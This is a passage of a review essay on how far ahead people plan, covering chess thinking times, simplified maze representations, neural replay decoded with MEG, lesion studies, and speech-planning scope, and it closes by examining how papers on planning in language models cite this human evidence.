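In one of their examples, a one-step search picks taking a pawn with the queen. A deep search shows that this capture lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black should offer to trade queens instead. Calculating is very useful in that position, but it has no benefit when both searches choose the same move.

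At every time limit, players spent more time on positions where calculating would help more. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time modestly more. Within individual games the relationship was weak, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the benefit of calculating explains only a little of how long a player spends on a particular move.

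Players can't know this benefit before they calculate, so Russek and colleagues made a second estimate. It assumes that a player starts with a rough value for each move and some idea of how wrong that value might be. If the ranges of plausible values for two moves overlap, calculating might change the player's choice. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the first estimate did. Players thought longer when calculating could have been useful, even if it turned out not to be. But the researchers used the deep search to work out how wrong the rough values were, so the second estimate may assume that players know their own errors better than they do.

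The same uncertainty may explain why people spend time on choices that hardly matter. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that strong players in fast online games thought longest when the best move was ahead of the second-best by about a tenth of a pawn. A player who knew the gap was so small would spend less time on the move, but she may need to calculate to find that out.

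Thinking also uses up clock time. Russek and colleagues estimated the effect of losing that time from how often players with a given position and time left went on to win. Each extra second reduced the chance of winning more when players had less time left, which implies that players should speed up as their clocks run down. They sped up less than the estimates implied they should, and were slowest in the middle of the game. They may play the opening quickly because they have memorised it.

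Some of these results have a simpler explanation. People generally take longer over harder choices, and positions where a deep search changes the best move may simply be more confusing. A player could slow down because she is confused, without sensing whether more thinking will help.

*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing two positions that each occurred more than 12,000 times. Calculating offered no benefit in one position and raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the other. Players with longer time limits thought longer in both, but the increase was much larger where calculating helped. Extra time also led to better moves in that position, up to a point, and made no difference to moves in the other. The improvement was largest for weaker players. However,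 the two positions can differ in ways other than the benefit of calculating, and because players choose their own time limits, those who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones.

### Simplifying the problem before planning

A person can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before she starts to search. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone moving a coffee table across a living room. If she considers what happens when she pulls the table but forgets the couch behind her, the problem is easier to solve, though her plan fails when she backs into the couch.

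They propose that people choose which details to include by weighing usefulness against complexity:

value of a representation = how well the resulting plan works in the real situation − number of details included

Suppose a person has to cross a maze and loses one point for each extra step she takes and each obstacle she keeps in mind. If she ignores a wall across the direct route, she will have to take four extra steps to get around it. Keeping that wall in mind loses her one point but saves four, so she should do it. She should ignore a wall in a far corner, because keeping it in mind would lose her a point and save none.

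To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people cross 12 mazes, each with seven visible obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include.

To check whether people simply notice whatever lies near their path, the researchers designed mazes with some obstacles that were far from the best route but important for finding it, because they blocked a tempting alternative. In one experiment with these mazes, 78 people saw the obstacles only before they started moving, and afterwards had to say which of two places had held an obstacle. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. When the researchers combined it with ten other possible explanations, including several based on search and on visual cues, removing the theory worsened the predictions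 more than removing any of the others.

These results complicate estimates of how people search. A chess player who concentrates on four pieces near the enemy king has a much smaller decision tree than one who considers the whole board, so she may be able to search it more deeply. If she passes over a rook move on the other side, we can't tell from her moves alone whether she pruned it after a quick look or left the rook out from the start.

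The theory also leaves a puzzle, because a person would seem to have to solve the maze before she could know which obstacles matter, and by then she would have no need to simplify it. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people simplify as they go. A person imagines the first part of a route, checks what lies along it, adds any relevant object to her mental picture, and continues the simulation from there. She can therefore plan a path to the door without thinking about the bookcase behind her. The paper's computer model makes useful predictions while representing only a few of the objects in a scene. However, a person who plans this way may miss a shorter route through a part of the room she had no reason to look at.

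## Brain recordings and brain damage

Choices, clicks and thinking times are only indirect evidence of what a person was considering. Brain recordings can sometimes show whether the person represented a later step before choosing, and studies of brain damage can show which regions people need to plan.

Studies of rats gave researchers the idea of searching brain activity for look-ahead. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which is active when the animal is in a particular spot. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings from rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. The positions represented by the rats' place cells swept forward along the paths the rats could take. In a later study, the sweeps closely matched the route the rat then took.

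### Decoding an object that isn't on the screen

Most of the human studies use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans* (Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues, 2016) used it with 12 people who had spent two or three days learning a network of six pictured objects. Each object led to two others, much like the boxes in the pruning experiment, and was worth between −5 and +5 pence. Participants had to choose four moves in advance. The values changed slightly from round to round, as did the pair of objects that would turn a running gain into a loss, so people couldn't just repeat a route that had worked.

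The researchers then decoded what people's brains were representing:

1. In a separate task, participants looked at the objects in random order. The researchers trained a classifier for each object to recognise the brain activity 200 milliseconds after it appeared. On recordings left out of the training, the classifiers picked the right object up to 54% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.
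2. In the main task, participants saw their starting object and then had up to a minute to plan with no object on the screen. The researchers ran the classifiers on every 10 milliseconds of this recording, which gave them six probabilities for each moment.
3. They checked whether the probabilities for connected objects tended to rise one after the other.

The last step uses a score called sequenceness. If object A leads to object B, and A(t) is the probability the classifier gives to A at time t, then for a time lag L:

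sequenceness = correlation of A(t) with B(t + L) − correlation of B(t) with A(t + L)

A positive score means the objects tend to appear in forward order, and a negative score means backward order. The score was most negative at a lag of 40 milliseconds, meaning that when the pattern for B appeared, the pattern for A tended to follow about 40 milliseconds later. These backward sequences ran through up to four objects in about 120 milliseconds.

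The sequences appeared before people chose, but chosen moves were no more strongly represented than rejected ones, and people didn't earn more on rounds with stronger sequences. The recordings show that people's knowledge of the network was active while they planned, but not that these sequences helped them plan. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Fast sequences before a choice

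Researchers call this kind of activity replay. A later study, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found replay that depended on how useful planning was. It tested 24 people in a game with two separate "worlds". Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path ended in a reward that drifted over time between 0 and 9 points. A round could begin with either of two pairs of shapes, and both pairs led to the same two paths.

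Suppose a player picks a diamond over a crown and earns 9 points. If she sees the diamond and crown again the next time she visits that world, she can repeat her choice. But if she sees the other pair, a pentagon and another shape, she has to know that the pentagon leads to the path that just earned her 9 points.

Before people chose, the pictures tended to appear in forward order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This replay was stronger when the pair of shapes had changed, which is when knowledge of the paths was most useful. Replay of the other world's paths showed no such increase.

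The increase was similar for the path a person went on to choose and the one she rejected, so it didn't predict her choice. Someone comparing two paths should represent both, so this isn't evidence against planning. But participants made a decision only at the start of a path, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't strictly need to evaluate the steps along it. A player could do well by remembering which shapes shared a payoff, so she might have replayed the pictures without using them to make her choice.

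### After a reward and at rest

Replay also occurs when no choice is coming up. After people in Wimmer's study saw how many points they had earned, their brains replayed paths backward, at about 40 milliseconds per picture. Their brains replayed the world they were not in more strongly when they hadn't visited it much lately. The researchers think this replay keeps memories from fading. When people returned to that world after stronger replay, their choices followed its estimated payoffs more consistently.

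*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar et al., 2020) found no sign that people making a choice represented the images they were about to reach. But after each outcome, people represented the states they had just left, and this replay was associated with more flexible choices. People may have done some planning before the next choice began. The task used by Wimmer and colleagues switched unpredictably between two worlds, which made it less useful to plan the next choice in advance. This may explain why they found replay before choices instead.

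In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, people first learned a rule for rearranging a sequence of objects, then saw new objects in a scrambled order. While they rested, their brains replayed the new objects in the order given by the rule, although they had never seen the objects in that order. Backward replay of a sequence increased greatly after that sequence led to a reward. The brain could use this ability to reorder objects for planning, but these people weren't choosing anything during the replay.

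It is also unclear how replay at rest affects later choices. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* discusses an experiment in which people learned six sequences of items and then found that one led to a reward. After a rest, they preferred other sequences with the same ending, although they had not recently been rewarded for them. The experimenters suggested that replay had spread the reward's value to those sequences. In that case, people could later choose by cached value without looking ahead. The paper proposes instead that replay occurs because memories bring related memories to mind, and simulates the experiment on that basis.

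Replay may also help people build a successor representation, which they could use for later choices instead of simulating each step. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* links replay to this representation.

### A slower, step-by-step simulation

*Consolidation of Sequential Planning* (Vikbladh and colleagues, 2024) reports a much slower signal while people were deciding. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. People learned a loop of nine objects, then decided whether to accept offers such as "start at the taxi, collect animals, stop at something red". Each animal on the way added 2 points and each other object subtracted 1, so an offer whose route contained two animals and one fruit was worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points.

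Vikbladh and colleagues didn't need to recognise individual objects to look for a simulation. They compared rounds that started at one object with rounds that started one object earlier in the loop. With a made-up loop and 800 milliseconds per object, a person who steps through it would represent:

| Time | Round starting at the taxi | Round starting one object earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Taxi | Frog |
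| 800 ms | Banana | Taxi |
| 1,600 ms | Fire engine | Banana |

The second round contains the same series as the first, delayed by one step. Among people whose choices fitted look-ahead, brain activity showed this kind of constant delay. Kuperwajs and colleagues estimated the pace at about 800 milliseconds per state. The signal came from the anterior medial temporal lobe, which includes part of the hippocampus. When tested again a week later, people planned more sequentially, and the signal had grown stronger in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

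This signal is probably the closest match to what people mean by thinking ahead, because it occurs before the choice in people who choose as if they had looked ahead. That link to behavior is weaker than one in which the signal predicts whether someone will accept a particular offer.

Chen, Callaway and their colleagues tested this interpretation by training a small artificial network on the same task. The network could request information about only one object at a time, so they could see which object it was processing. It moved to the next object in the loop 97% of the time, and its activity showed the same delay. They had withheld the reward and stopping rules to prevent it from memorising the answers, which left it little alternative to stepping through the loop. The test therefore shows that step-by-step simulation can produce the delay, but it doesn't rule out other causes in people.

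Three steps take 120 milliseconds in the fast backward sequences and 2.4 seconds at the slower pace. Kuperwajs and colleagues think the slower process is more likely to match people's conscious experience of planning. They consider it an open question whether the two processes have different functions.

### Finding sequences in noisy signals

The fast sequences are harder to establish than the phrase "the brain replayed the path" suggests, because researchers usually detect them as a slight statistical tendency across many seconds of uncertain classifier outputs. In Kurth-Nelson's study, the average sequenceness score at 40 milliseconds was only −0.0083, but it was consistent across participants.

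Researchers check whether noise could explain such a score by shuffling the labels, so that the analysis looks for connections the task doesn't contain. Brain rhythms unrelated to the task could still produce a high score after shuffling. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used 28 arrangements of the labels and took the highest score at any lag as their threshold. The real score exceeded this threshold, but with so few arrangements the test can't give a probability below about 1 in 28, or 3.6%.

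The score also subtracts backward order from forward order, so fewer forward sequences would look the same as more backward ones. The researchers think a drop in forward sequences is the unlikely explanation, because it would mean that forward sequences were present at every other lag.

The studies also disagree, which is a more serious problem. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues found backward sequences during planning, Wimmer and colleagues found only forward ones, and Eldar and colleagues found no upcoming states. Wimmer and colleagues also found a second forward signal before choices, at a lag of about 190 to 200 milliseconds, but it was unrelated to anything else they measured. The tasks differ enough that all of these results could be correct. But when researchers can search many lags in two directions, a new sequence is more convincing if it also predicts something about behaviour.

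Many of these studies also rely on temporally delayed linear modelling or a variant of it; Kern and colleagues (2024) list examples from research on rest, planning and memory. The method tests whether the signal for one item predicts the signal for another a fixed time later. An undiscovered flaw in it could affect several findings that appear independent.

There is also some doubt about where the signals come from. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained their classifiers on people looking at pictures, so the classifiers were probably detecting activity in visual areas. The researchers think the signals are unlikely to have come directly from the hippocampus. Wimmer and colleagues did find increased hippocampal activity when replay began, but they treat that analysis as exploratory. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, locates activity better but is much slower. *Offline replay supports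 planning in human reinforcement learning* used it to connect activity during rest with later planning, but notes that functional MRI can't easily provide direct evidence of a sequence.

Failing to decode a later step is weak evidence that a person didn't consider it. A classifier trained on brain recordings made while people looked at a taxi might miss someone thinking the word "taxi", or thinking only that the next object is worth 2 points.

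### Four-in-a-row after brain damage

Decoding brain recordings, like probing a language model, can show that information is present without showing that anything uses it. Researchers can study people with brain damage to test whether they can still plan without a particular region. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the midline, is a natural region to test because people with damage there have trouble planning errands and solving the Tower of London puzzle, and they describe imagined future events in less detail.

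In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues had 10 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex play 40 games of four-in-a-row against computer opponents. They compared them with 8 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people of similar age. They then fitted the four-in-a-row search program to each person's moves to find out which parts of planning were impaired.

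| | Compared with people with other brain damage | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Lower | Lower |
| Overlooking patterns on the board | More often | More often |
| Planning depth | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Weighing of different patterns | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The patients were most clearly impaired at noticing what was on the board. They may not have looked at the important squares, or they may have seen the pieces without recognizing that together they formed a threat. Holton and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to find out which.

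The evidence for shallower planning is weaker. The patients planned less deeply than people with other brain damage and than the two comparison groups pooled, but the difference from healthy people alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

The patients' ability to judge which patterns are valuable seems unimpaired, but the study can't establish this. The two comparisons gave p-values of 0.072 and 0.078, nearly the same as the inconclusive result for depth. With only 10 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate impairment.

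The location of the damage seems to matter more than its size. Patients with more damage in this region played worse, while the total amount of damage didn't predict how well they played. Both groups of patients also had similar scores on tests of memory, attention and reasoning. But three of the 10 patients had damage that extended into neighbouring regions. The healthy group also had more education, although the main results held after adjusting for age and education.

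Holton and colleagues also gave a version of the two-step task to 30 people with ventromedial damage, 19 with other damage and 20 healthy people. The groups didn't differ, but none reliably showed the look-ahead pattern, so the task couldn't have revealed a loss of look-ahead. People in all three groups slowed down after rare transitions, so they had learned which ones were unusual, but they didn't seem to use this knowledge when choosing. Older people often show less look-ahead in this task, and the task offers little reward for the effort of looking ahead.

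### Needing a region and needing a sequence

If damage to a brain region makes planning worse, planning depends on something that region does, but that may not be look-ahead. For example, someone who overlooks a threat will plan badly even if she can still imagine five moves ahead. If damage makes no difference, another region may have taken over.

Both recordings and damage studies suggest that the hippocampus contributes to planning. At choice points, activity in rats' place cells sweeps ahead of the animal's position, and Holton and colleagues cite studies in which hippocampal damage reduced model-based planning in rodents and in people doing the two-step task. But a person with a damaged hippocampus might plan less because she can't remember which symbol leads to which screen, whether or not she would normally replay the sequence. To test whether replay itself affects a choice, researchers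 would have to disrupt it just before the choice while leaving the person's memory of the task intact, which none of the human studies described here did.

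## How far ahead people plan a sentence

People can take their time choosing a chess move or a route through a maze, but in conversation they produce two or three words a second, usually without noticing how they choose them. Psychologists use the term "planning scope" for how much of an utterance a speaker has prepared when she starts to say it. Scope differs from planning depth because a speaker may have the last word of a sentence ready without having compared it with an alternative, and that word may not have influenced her first one.

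### From a message to sounds

Someone describing a picture of bees stinging a man starts with a message, an idea of who is doing what to whom, which has no word order yet. She chooses words and gives them grammatical roles, beginning either with the bees ("Bees are stinging a man") or, as people tend to prefer, with the human ("A man is being stung by bees"). She then puts the words in order, retrieves their sounds and moves her lips and tongue to say them.

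Choosing a word and retrieving its sounds seem to be separate steps. An Italian speaker who has the word for "pen" on the tip of her tongue usually knows the word is feminine, even though she can't say it.

The steps can overlap, so a speaker might retrieve the sounds of "man" while still choosing the word "bees". Psychologists call this incremental production. Kempen and Hoenkamp (1982), in *Incremental sentence generation*, observe that people can start speaking when they know only part of what they want to say and work out the rest as they go. In the most radical version of this theory, a speaker begins as soon as she has prepared the first phonological word, which is roughly one main word plus any short unstressed words attached to it.

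Such a speaker would resemble a greedy player. *How Incremental Is Language Production?* (Ferreira and Swets, 2002) gives the example of someone who wants to say that 10 and 7 make 17. If "ten" comes to mind first, she says it and is then committed to a sentence like "Ten and seven make seventeen". She never has to compare this with "Seventeen is the sum of ten and seven".

People seem to build sentences around whichever word is available first. In a 1986 experiment by Kathryn Bock, people who had just seen the word "worship" were more likely to describe a picture of lightning striking a church by starting with the church. Victor Ferreira later found that people produced sentences more easily with "gave" than with "donated". "Gave" allows both "I gave the children toys" and "I gave toys to the children", so a speaker can put either noun right after the verb.

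Other evidence suggests that speakers sometimes consider two word orders before starting. People can say "Mary introduced the new neighbor to Bill" or "Mary introduced to Bill the new neighbor", and some verbs appear in the second pattern more often than others. Speakers took longer to start when their sentence didn't fit the verb's usual pattern. Ferreira and Swets infer that both orders were active and competing. This competition is closer to comparing alternatives, but two familiar patterns can compete without the speaker considering the consequences of either.

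### Slips that bring later words forward

A speaker who means to say "a reading list" may say "a leading list". The "l" of "list" has come out one word early, so she must have retrieved it before saying "reading". A speaker who says "I'm writing a mother to my letter" has evidently chosen both nouns before saying the first, then swapped them. Merrill Garrett's 1975 analysis of swaps between words in different phrases suggested that speakers can prepare a good deal of a sentence in advance.

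People make speech errors only about once every 1,000 words. These errors show that a later word can be available early, but they don't show how often this happens. They may be more common when people have planned unusually far ahead, because more words are then available to be said by mistake.

Speakers pause, repeat themselves or say words such as "um" roughly once every 20 words, which suggests that they often start talking before they have prepared everything. In one study of spontaneous speech, pauses longer than a fifth of a second came before about 20% of clauses. Another found that people hesitated before certain kinds of clause when speaking spontaneously, but not when reading the same words aloud. Speakers may therefore pause to plan one clause at a time. Or they may pause because a complicated clause expresses a complicated idea, which takes longer to think of regardless of the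 grammar.

### How long people take to start

Researchers measure planning scope, or how far ahead people plan a sentence, by making the end of the sentence harder and checking whether speakers take longer to begin. If they do, they must have started working on the end before they spoke.

In a Dutch experiment by Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri, people received a phrase such as "the water", heard the question "What do you seek?" and had to answer in a full sentence as quickly as possible. Only the complexity of the first phonological word affected how soon they started speaking. When they had time to prepare carefully, the complexity of the whole sentence affected how soon they started.

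Roelofs (1998), in *Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production*, tested whether people benefit from knowing a later word in advance. He used Dutch verbs that come with a separate particle, like "look up" in English. The particle comes first in some forms and the verb comes first in others. On each trial, people said one of three phrases as quickly as possible. They were faster when all three phrases shared their first part, but sharing the second part didn't help. If speakers had been preparing both parts at once, knowing either part in advance should have saved time.

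These experiments mainly concern how speakers prepare sounds. Speakers may choose words further ahead. Antje Meyer had people describe pictures while hearing a distracting word. They started speaking later when the distractor was related in meaning to either the first or the second noun of their sentence. A distractor that sounded like one of the nouns made a difference only if that noun was the first. Before speaking, people had apparently begun choosing both nouns but had retrieved the sounds of only the first.

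A speaker can plan the meaning of a sentence far ahead but its sounds only a short way ahead. She still has to know the first sound of the next word to choose between "a" and "an".

### Where speakers look

Eye tracking lets researchers follow this preparation after a speaker starts talking. Someone describing the bee picture typically looks at the man for about a second before saying "a man". While saying "is being stung by", she looks at the bees for about a second and then names them. People look longer at objects whose names are harder to retrieve, which suggests they often find each name shortly before they need it.

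People often need more than 900 milliseconds to start naming a single picture, but someone speaking at 150 words a minute says a word every 400 milliseconds. To speak fluently, people generally have to prepare one word while saying another.

People probably form the message earlier than their eye movements suggest. Speakers can recognise what is happening in a simple drawing within a few tenths of a second, without moving their eyes. So the speaker probably knew about the bees before she looked at them to retrieve their name.

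Speakers don't need a complete message before they start talking. In *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation*, Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) tracked the eyes of people producing unscripted phrases with two nouns and descriptive words. They found that speakers could add new elements to the message after they had begun talking.

### Speaking while adding

To test how much people prepare before speaking, Ferreira and Swets made the last word of a sentence hard to work out. In their first experiment, people saw sums such as 21 + 26 and gave the answer aloud. One group said only the number, a second said "Forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-seven". The researchers analysed data from 32 people in each group.

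They varied the difficulty of the two columns separately. A column was easy if its digits added up to less than 5 and hard if they added up to more than 5:

| Sum | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 21 + 22 = 43 | Easy | Easy |
| 21 + 26 = 47 | Easy | Hard |
| 21 + 62 = 83 | Hard | Easy |
| 21 + 66 = 87 | Hard | Hard |

An incremental speaker in the third group could begin "The answer is" at once and do the sum while saying those words, so the difficulty of the sum would not affect when she started. In the other groups, she could start as soon as she knew the tens, and only a hard tens column would delay her.

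The three groups took almost exactly the same time to start speaking, averaging 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds. Whichever sentence people used, a hard tens column delayed the start by about 200 milliseconds and a hard ones column by about 270. A hard column changed the duration of the spoken words by less than 40 milliseconds, and sometimes made them shorter. People seem to have worked out the whole answer before they started speaking.

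But these participants had no reason to hurry and were trying to be correct. In a second experiment, 50 people saw a shrinking bar that ended in a loud beep after two to four seconds, and had to start speaking before then. They always used the form "The answer is forty-seven". Some sums were the same as before:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before speaking | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
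| Extra delay from hard tens | 203 ms | No reliable delay |
| Extra delay from hard ones | 274 ms | 26 ms |
| Average length of "the answer is" | 460 ms | 750 ms |
| Correct answers | 94% | 96% |

(The two extra delays without a deadline are averages over all three groups.)

Under the deadline, people put off much of the calculation until they were speaking. They said "the answer is" more slowly when either column was hard, and took about 90 milliseconds longer to say the tens when the ones were hard. So they were still calculating the last digit while saying the one before it. On easier sums such as 24 + 5, a hard ones column delayed the start by 22 milliseconds but lengthened "the answer is" by 106 milliseconds.

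Ferreira and Swets emphasise that the ones column affected when people started speaking, even though they said the ones digit last. They conclude that people planned at least some aspects of the final word before speaking, and that the most radical incremental theory is wrong.

The delay doesn't show that people knew the final digit when they began to speak. With a deadline, the delay was about a tenth as long as without one, and the tens, which people had to say first, had no effect on it. Many people learn to add from the right, so they may have only just begun the ones column when they started to talk. That would mean they had considered the end of the sentence but hadn't finished working it out.

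The task also differs from most conversation because the speaker doesn't know what she wants to say until she has done the sum. This makes it a good test of whether people can work out a sentence's content while speaking, but a less direct test of how early they choose words for an idea they already have. Ferreira and Swets cite work by Zenzi Griffin that is closer to ordinary speech. Her participants named a pictured object at the end of a sentence beginning "They saw the", and they started speaking at different times depending on how common the object's name was.

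### Planning in speaking order

In an earlier experiment by Marc Brysbaert and colleagues, French and Dutch speakers solved sums such as 21 + 4. French puts the tens first ("twenty-five"), while Dutch puts the units first ("five-and-twenty"). French speakers started speaking 56 milliseconds sooner when they saw 21 + 4 than when they saw 4 + 21, while Dutch speakers started 51 milliseconds sooner with 4 + 21. When people typed the answers instead, the difference between languages disappeared.

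Brysbaert and colleagues thought speakers started talking as soon as they had planned the first part of the number. Ferreira and Swets suggest that people may instead plan the whole number before speaking, but find it easier to plan the parts in the order they will say them. So someone who prepares words from left to right may have prepared one word or all of them before speaking.

### Time, memory and grammar

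How far ahead people plan a sentence depends on time pressure. In the arithmetic experiments, people with a deadline started speaking 70% sooner and were just as accurate. Their sentences took about half a second longer to say, but they still finished about a second sooner. Most people without a deadline didn't choose this faster method, perhaps because calculating while speaking is tiring.

Memory gives speakers another reason to limit their planning, because they have to remember a word prepared early until they say it. *Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) cites evidence that the amount people plan depends on how much else they have to think about. It also describes a tendency to say available words promptly, which frees memory for other things.

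Grammar affects which words a speaker needs early. Fernanda Ferreira proposed that a noun can't become the subject of a sentence until the speaker has chosen a verb, so the speaker has to prepare at least the subject and verb before starting. A 1975 experiment by James Lindsley supports this. People describing one person touching another began before they had prepared the object of the sentence, but not before they knew the verb. The deadline experiment suggests that people sometimes also start preparing words that come after the verb. Ferreira and Swets think the verb "is" may require this because it links the subject to what follows.

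In *Ways of looking ahead*, Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson (2013) asked whether people plan words in the order they say them or according to their grammatical relations. If they plan by grammatical relations, they might prepare a verb and its distant object before the words between them. Upadhye and Futrell cite this study as evidence that planning can follow grammatical relations, but they conclude from the wider literature that speakers switch between the two methods depending on the language, the sentence and the demands on memory.

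As with the errands that people planned out of order, a single number can't describe a plan with gaps in it.

### Words that fit what comes later

Upadhye and Futrell looked for signs of early planning in recorded telephone conversations. They measured how much easier a word is to guess once you know what the speaker said next. In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", many verbs could follow the first six words, but the ending makes "send" much more likely. Their main measure is:

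information from later words = log P(word | earlier and later words) − log P(word | earlier words)

P is the probability of the word given the context after the bar. Suppose, as a made-up example, that "send" has a probability of 1% given only the earlier words and 40% given the words on both sides. The later words contribute the natural log of 0.4 / 0.01, or about 3.7. After "I went to the post office to", the probability might already be 40% and rise only to 60% with the later words, which would then contribute about 0.4.

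To estimate these probabilities, they trained a small language model on recorded conversations, sometimes moving a word to the end so the model could predict it from the text on both sides. They used this model only as a measuring tool, not as a theory of how people speak.

Across 435,795 words from fluent utterances, people said words faster when the later context made them easier to predict. This held after controlling for how common and how long each word was, how fast the person spoke, and how predictable the word was from the earlier context. The later context had the stronger effect.

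One explanation is that people hurry through a word when they have the next ones ready, and stretch it when they need time to find them. Ferreira and Swets's speakers drew out "the answer is" under a deadline because they needed that time. If this also happens in ordinary conversation, people often have later words partly ready while they are saying the current one.

The measure can't show that speakers plan later words in advance, because it is symmetrical. A speaker may choose "send" because she already plans to mention the mail, or she may say "send" first and then think of "through the mail". The association between the words is the same in both cases. Familiar phrases could also be quicker to say because people have practised them, even if speakers retrieve each word only when they reach it.

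Upadhye and Futrell then studied 773 utterances in which people said a wrong word and corrected it. One speaker mentioned the Soviet "military", changed it to "government", and then said it might "completely roll over and disappear". The researchers tested what distinguished each wrong word from the other 14,115 words in the study's vocabulary.

Wrong words tended to be common, predictable from the earlier context, and similar to the intended word in meaning and sound. But words that fitted the later context well were less likely to appear as errors. In the Soviet example, the later words contributed 0.86 to the predictability of "government" and 0.25 to that of "military". The researchers suggest that earlier words make a speaker more likely to choose an easy continuation, while her plan for the rest of the sentence helps keep out words that don't fit. A slip may occur when that plan has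 too little influence.

That would be full look-ahead, since a later part of the sentence would be affecting the choice of the present word. However, the study included only slips that speakers corrected. A speaker may not notice or bother to fix a wrong word that suits the rest of her sentence, and the study would then miss it. The speaker also produced the later words to go with her intended word, so the wrong one would naturally fit them less well. Experiments that make a later word harder and measure the effect on an earlier one, as Ferreira and Swets did, are stronger evidence that the speaker had begun working on the later word.

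### Preparing a reply or predicting a speaker

A listener who hears "She takes her coffee with milk and" may predict "sugar" but can't control whether the speaker says it, whereas a speaker who plans to say "sugar" can make it the next word. Research on language models doesn't always distinguish predicting someone else's words from planning one's own. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites Ferreira and Swets, Lee and colleagues, a review by Falk Huettig, and a study by Mathias Barthel and others as evidence that people plan ahead for the words they say.

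Huettig (2015), in *Four central questions about prediction in language processing*, reviews how people anticipate words while understanding language. He proposes that they do this in several ways, one of which uses the mechanisms of speech production. But evidence that a listener expected a word doesn't show how far ahead she plans her own sentences. Huettig calls prediction an important aspect of language processing but not a fundamental principle of it, and Huettig and Mani (2016), in *Is prediction necessary to understand language?*, conclude that it probably isn't necessary.

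In *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Barthel, Sauppe and colleagues (2016) studied how early people start planning a reply while someone else is still talking. A German speaker heard someone list the objects on a screen, then had to name the remaining objects on her own screen. The researchers could tell from her eye movements when she switched from following the other person's list to preparing hers.

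*Timing in Conversation* describes an experiment in which people heard quiz questions about the film character known as 007, with "007" either in the middle or at the end. They answered sooner when it came in the middle, so they had probably begun preparing the answer before the question finished.

Other experiments suggest that people often wait until the other person has nearly finished speaking before they plan most of their reply. *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* describes studies where people tapped their fingers or tracked a target during a conversation. Their performance on this second task suffered mainly in the last half second of the other person's turn, which suggests that most of the effort of planning came then. *Working Together* suggests people wait because listening and planning both take mental effort, so doing them together should be hard. The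 quiz result may depend on using questions whose answers are clear well before the question ends.

These studies measure when someone starts planning a reply, which doesn't necessarily show how much of it she plans ahead. She could start planning two seconds before the other speaker stops and have only the first word ready when her turn comes. The replies in Barthel's task were also short lists of visible objects, so they provide little evidence about how people plan long sentences.

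## The reasons for carrying the human evidence over to models

Three papers on planning in language models introduce the human evidence in a sentence or two. Men and colleagues write that people look ahead when they plan, cite Baumeister and colleagues' theory of pragmatic prospection, and base a hypothesis about models on it. Maar and colleagues write that people plan ahead for the words they say, and that similar mechanisms "could plausibly apply" in language models. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, start from the claim that people think ahead while speaking, then ask whether models do the same.

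None of these papers treats human look-ahead as proof of anything about models. They use it to motivate experiments whose results don't depend on how people plan. The comparison still affects which hypotheses researchers test and how readers interpret ambiguous results. Someone who expects models to plan as people do may accept a successful probe as evidence of planning when it is only evidence that some information is present.

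### What the citations support

Wu and colleagues' opening sentence begins with people thinking ahead while they speak but ends with people predicting "upcoming language input", which is what listeners do. Of its three citations, Huettig's review is about listeners, the experiment by Barthel and colleagues is about when speakers start preparing a reply, and the 1951 book by the psychologist George Miller is older than nearly all the experiments on speech planning. The studies of speech errors and starting times would have better supported the claim that people think ahead while they speak.

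The evidence that listeners think ahead is also not fully settled. Huettig and Mani point out that some people don't seem to predict language at all, and that most of the evidence comes from experiments whose design encourages prediction.

Maar and colleagues' claim has better support, because they also cite studies of speakers planning their own sentences.

Confusing listeners with speakers is a bigger problem with language models, because a model predicts the next token and, when it writes, its prediction becomes its output. If its activations contain a later word, the model may be anticipating where the text is going, as a listener would, or preparing to take it there, as a speaker would.

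Maar and colleagues' definitions help to separate these. They define forward planning as creating a representation, at an early position, of a word the model will produce later, and backward planning as using that representation to produce the words in between. "Backward" here refers to the later word's influence on earlier ones, not to the order of thinking, as it does when someone plans a dinner date from the last step. A listener who expects "sugar" does something like forward planning, but she doesn't choose the words that lead up to it. Evidence that a later word affects earlier ones therefore points to something much closer to what speakers do.

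### The look-ahead hypothesis

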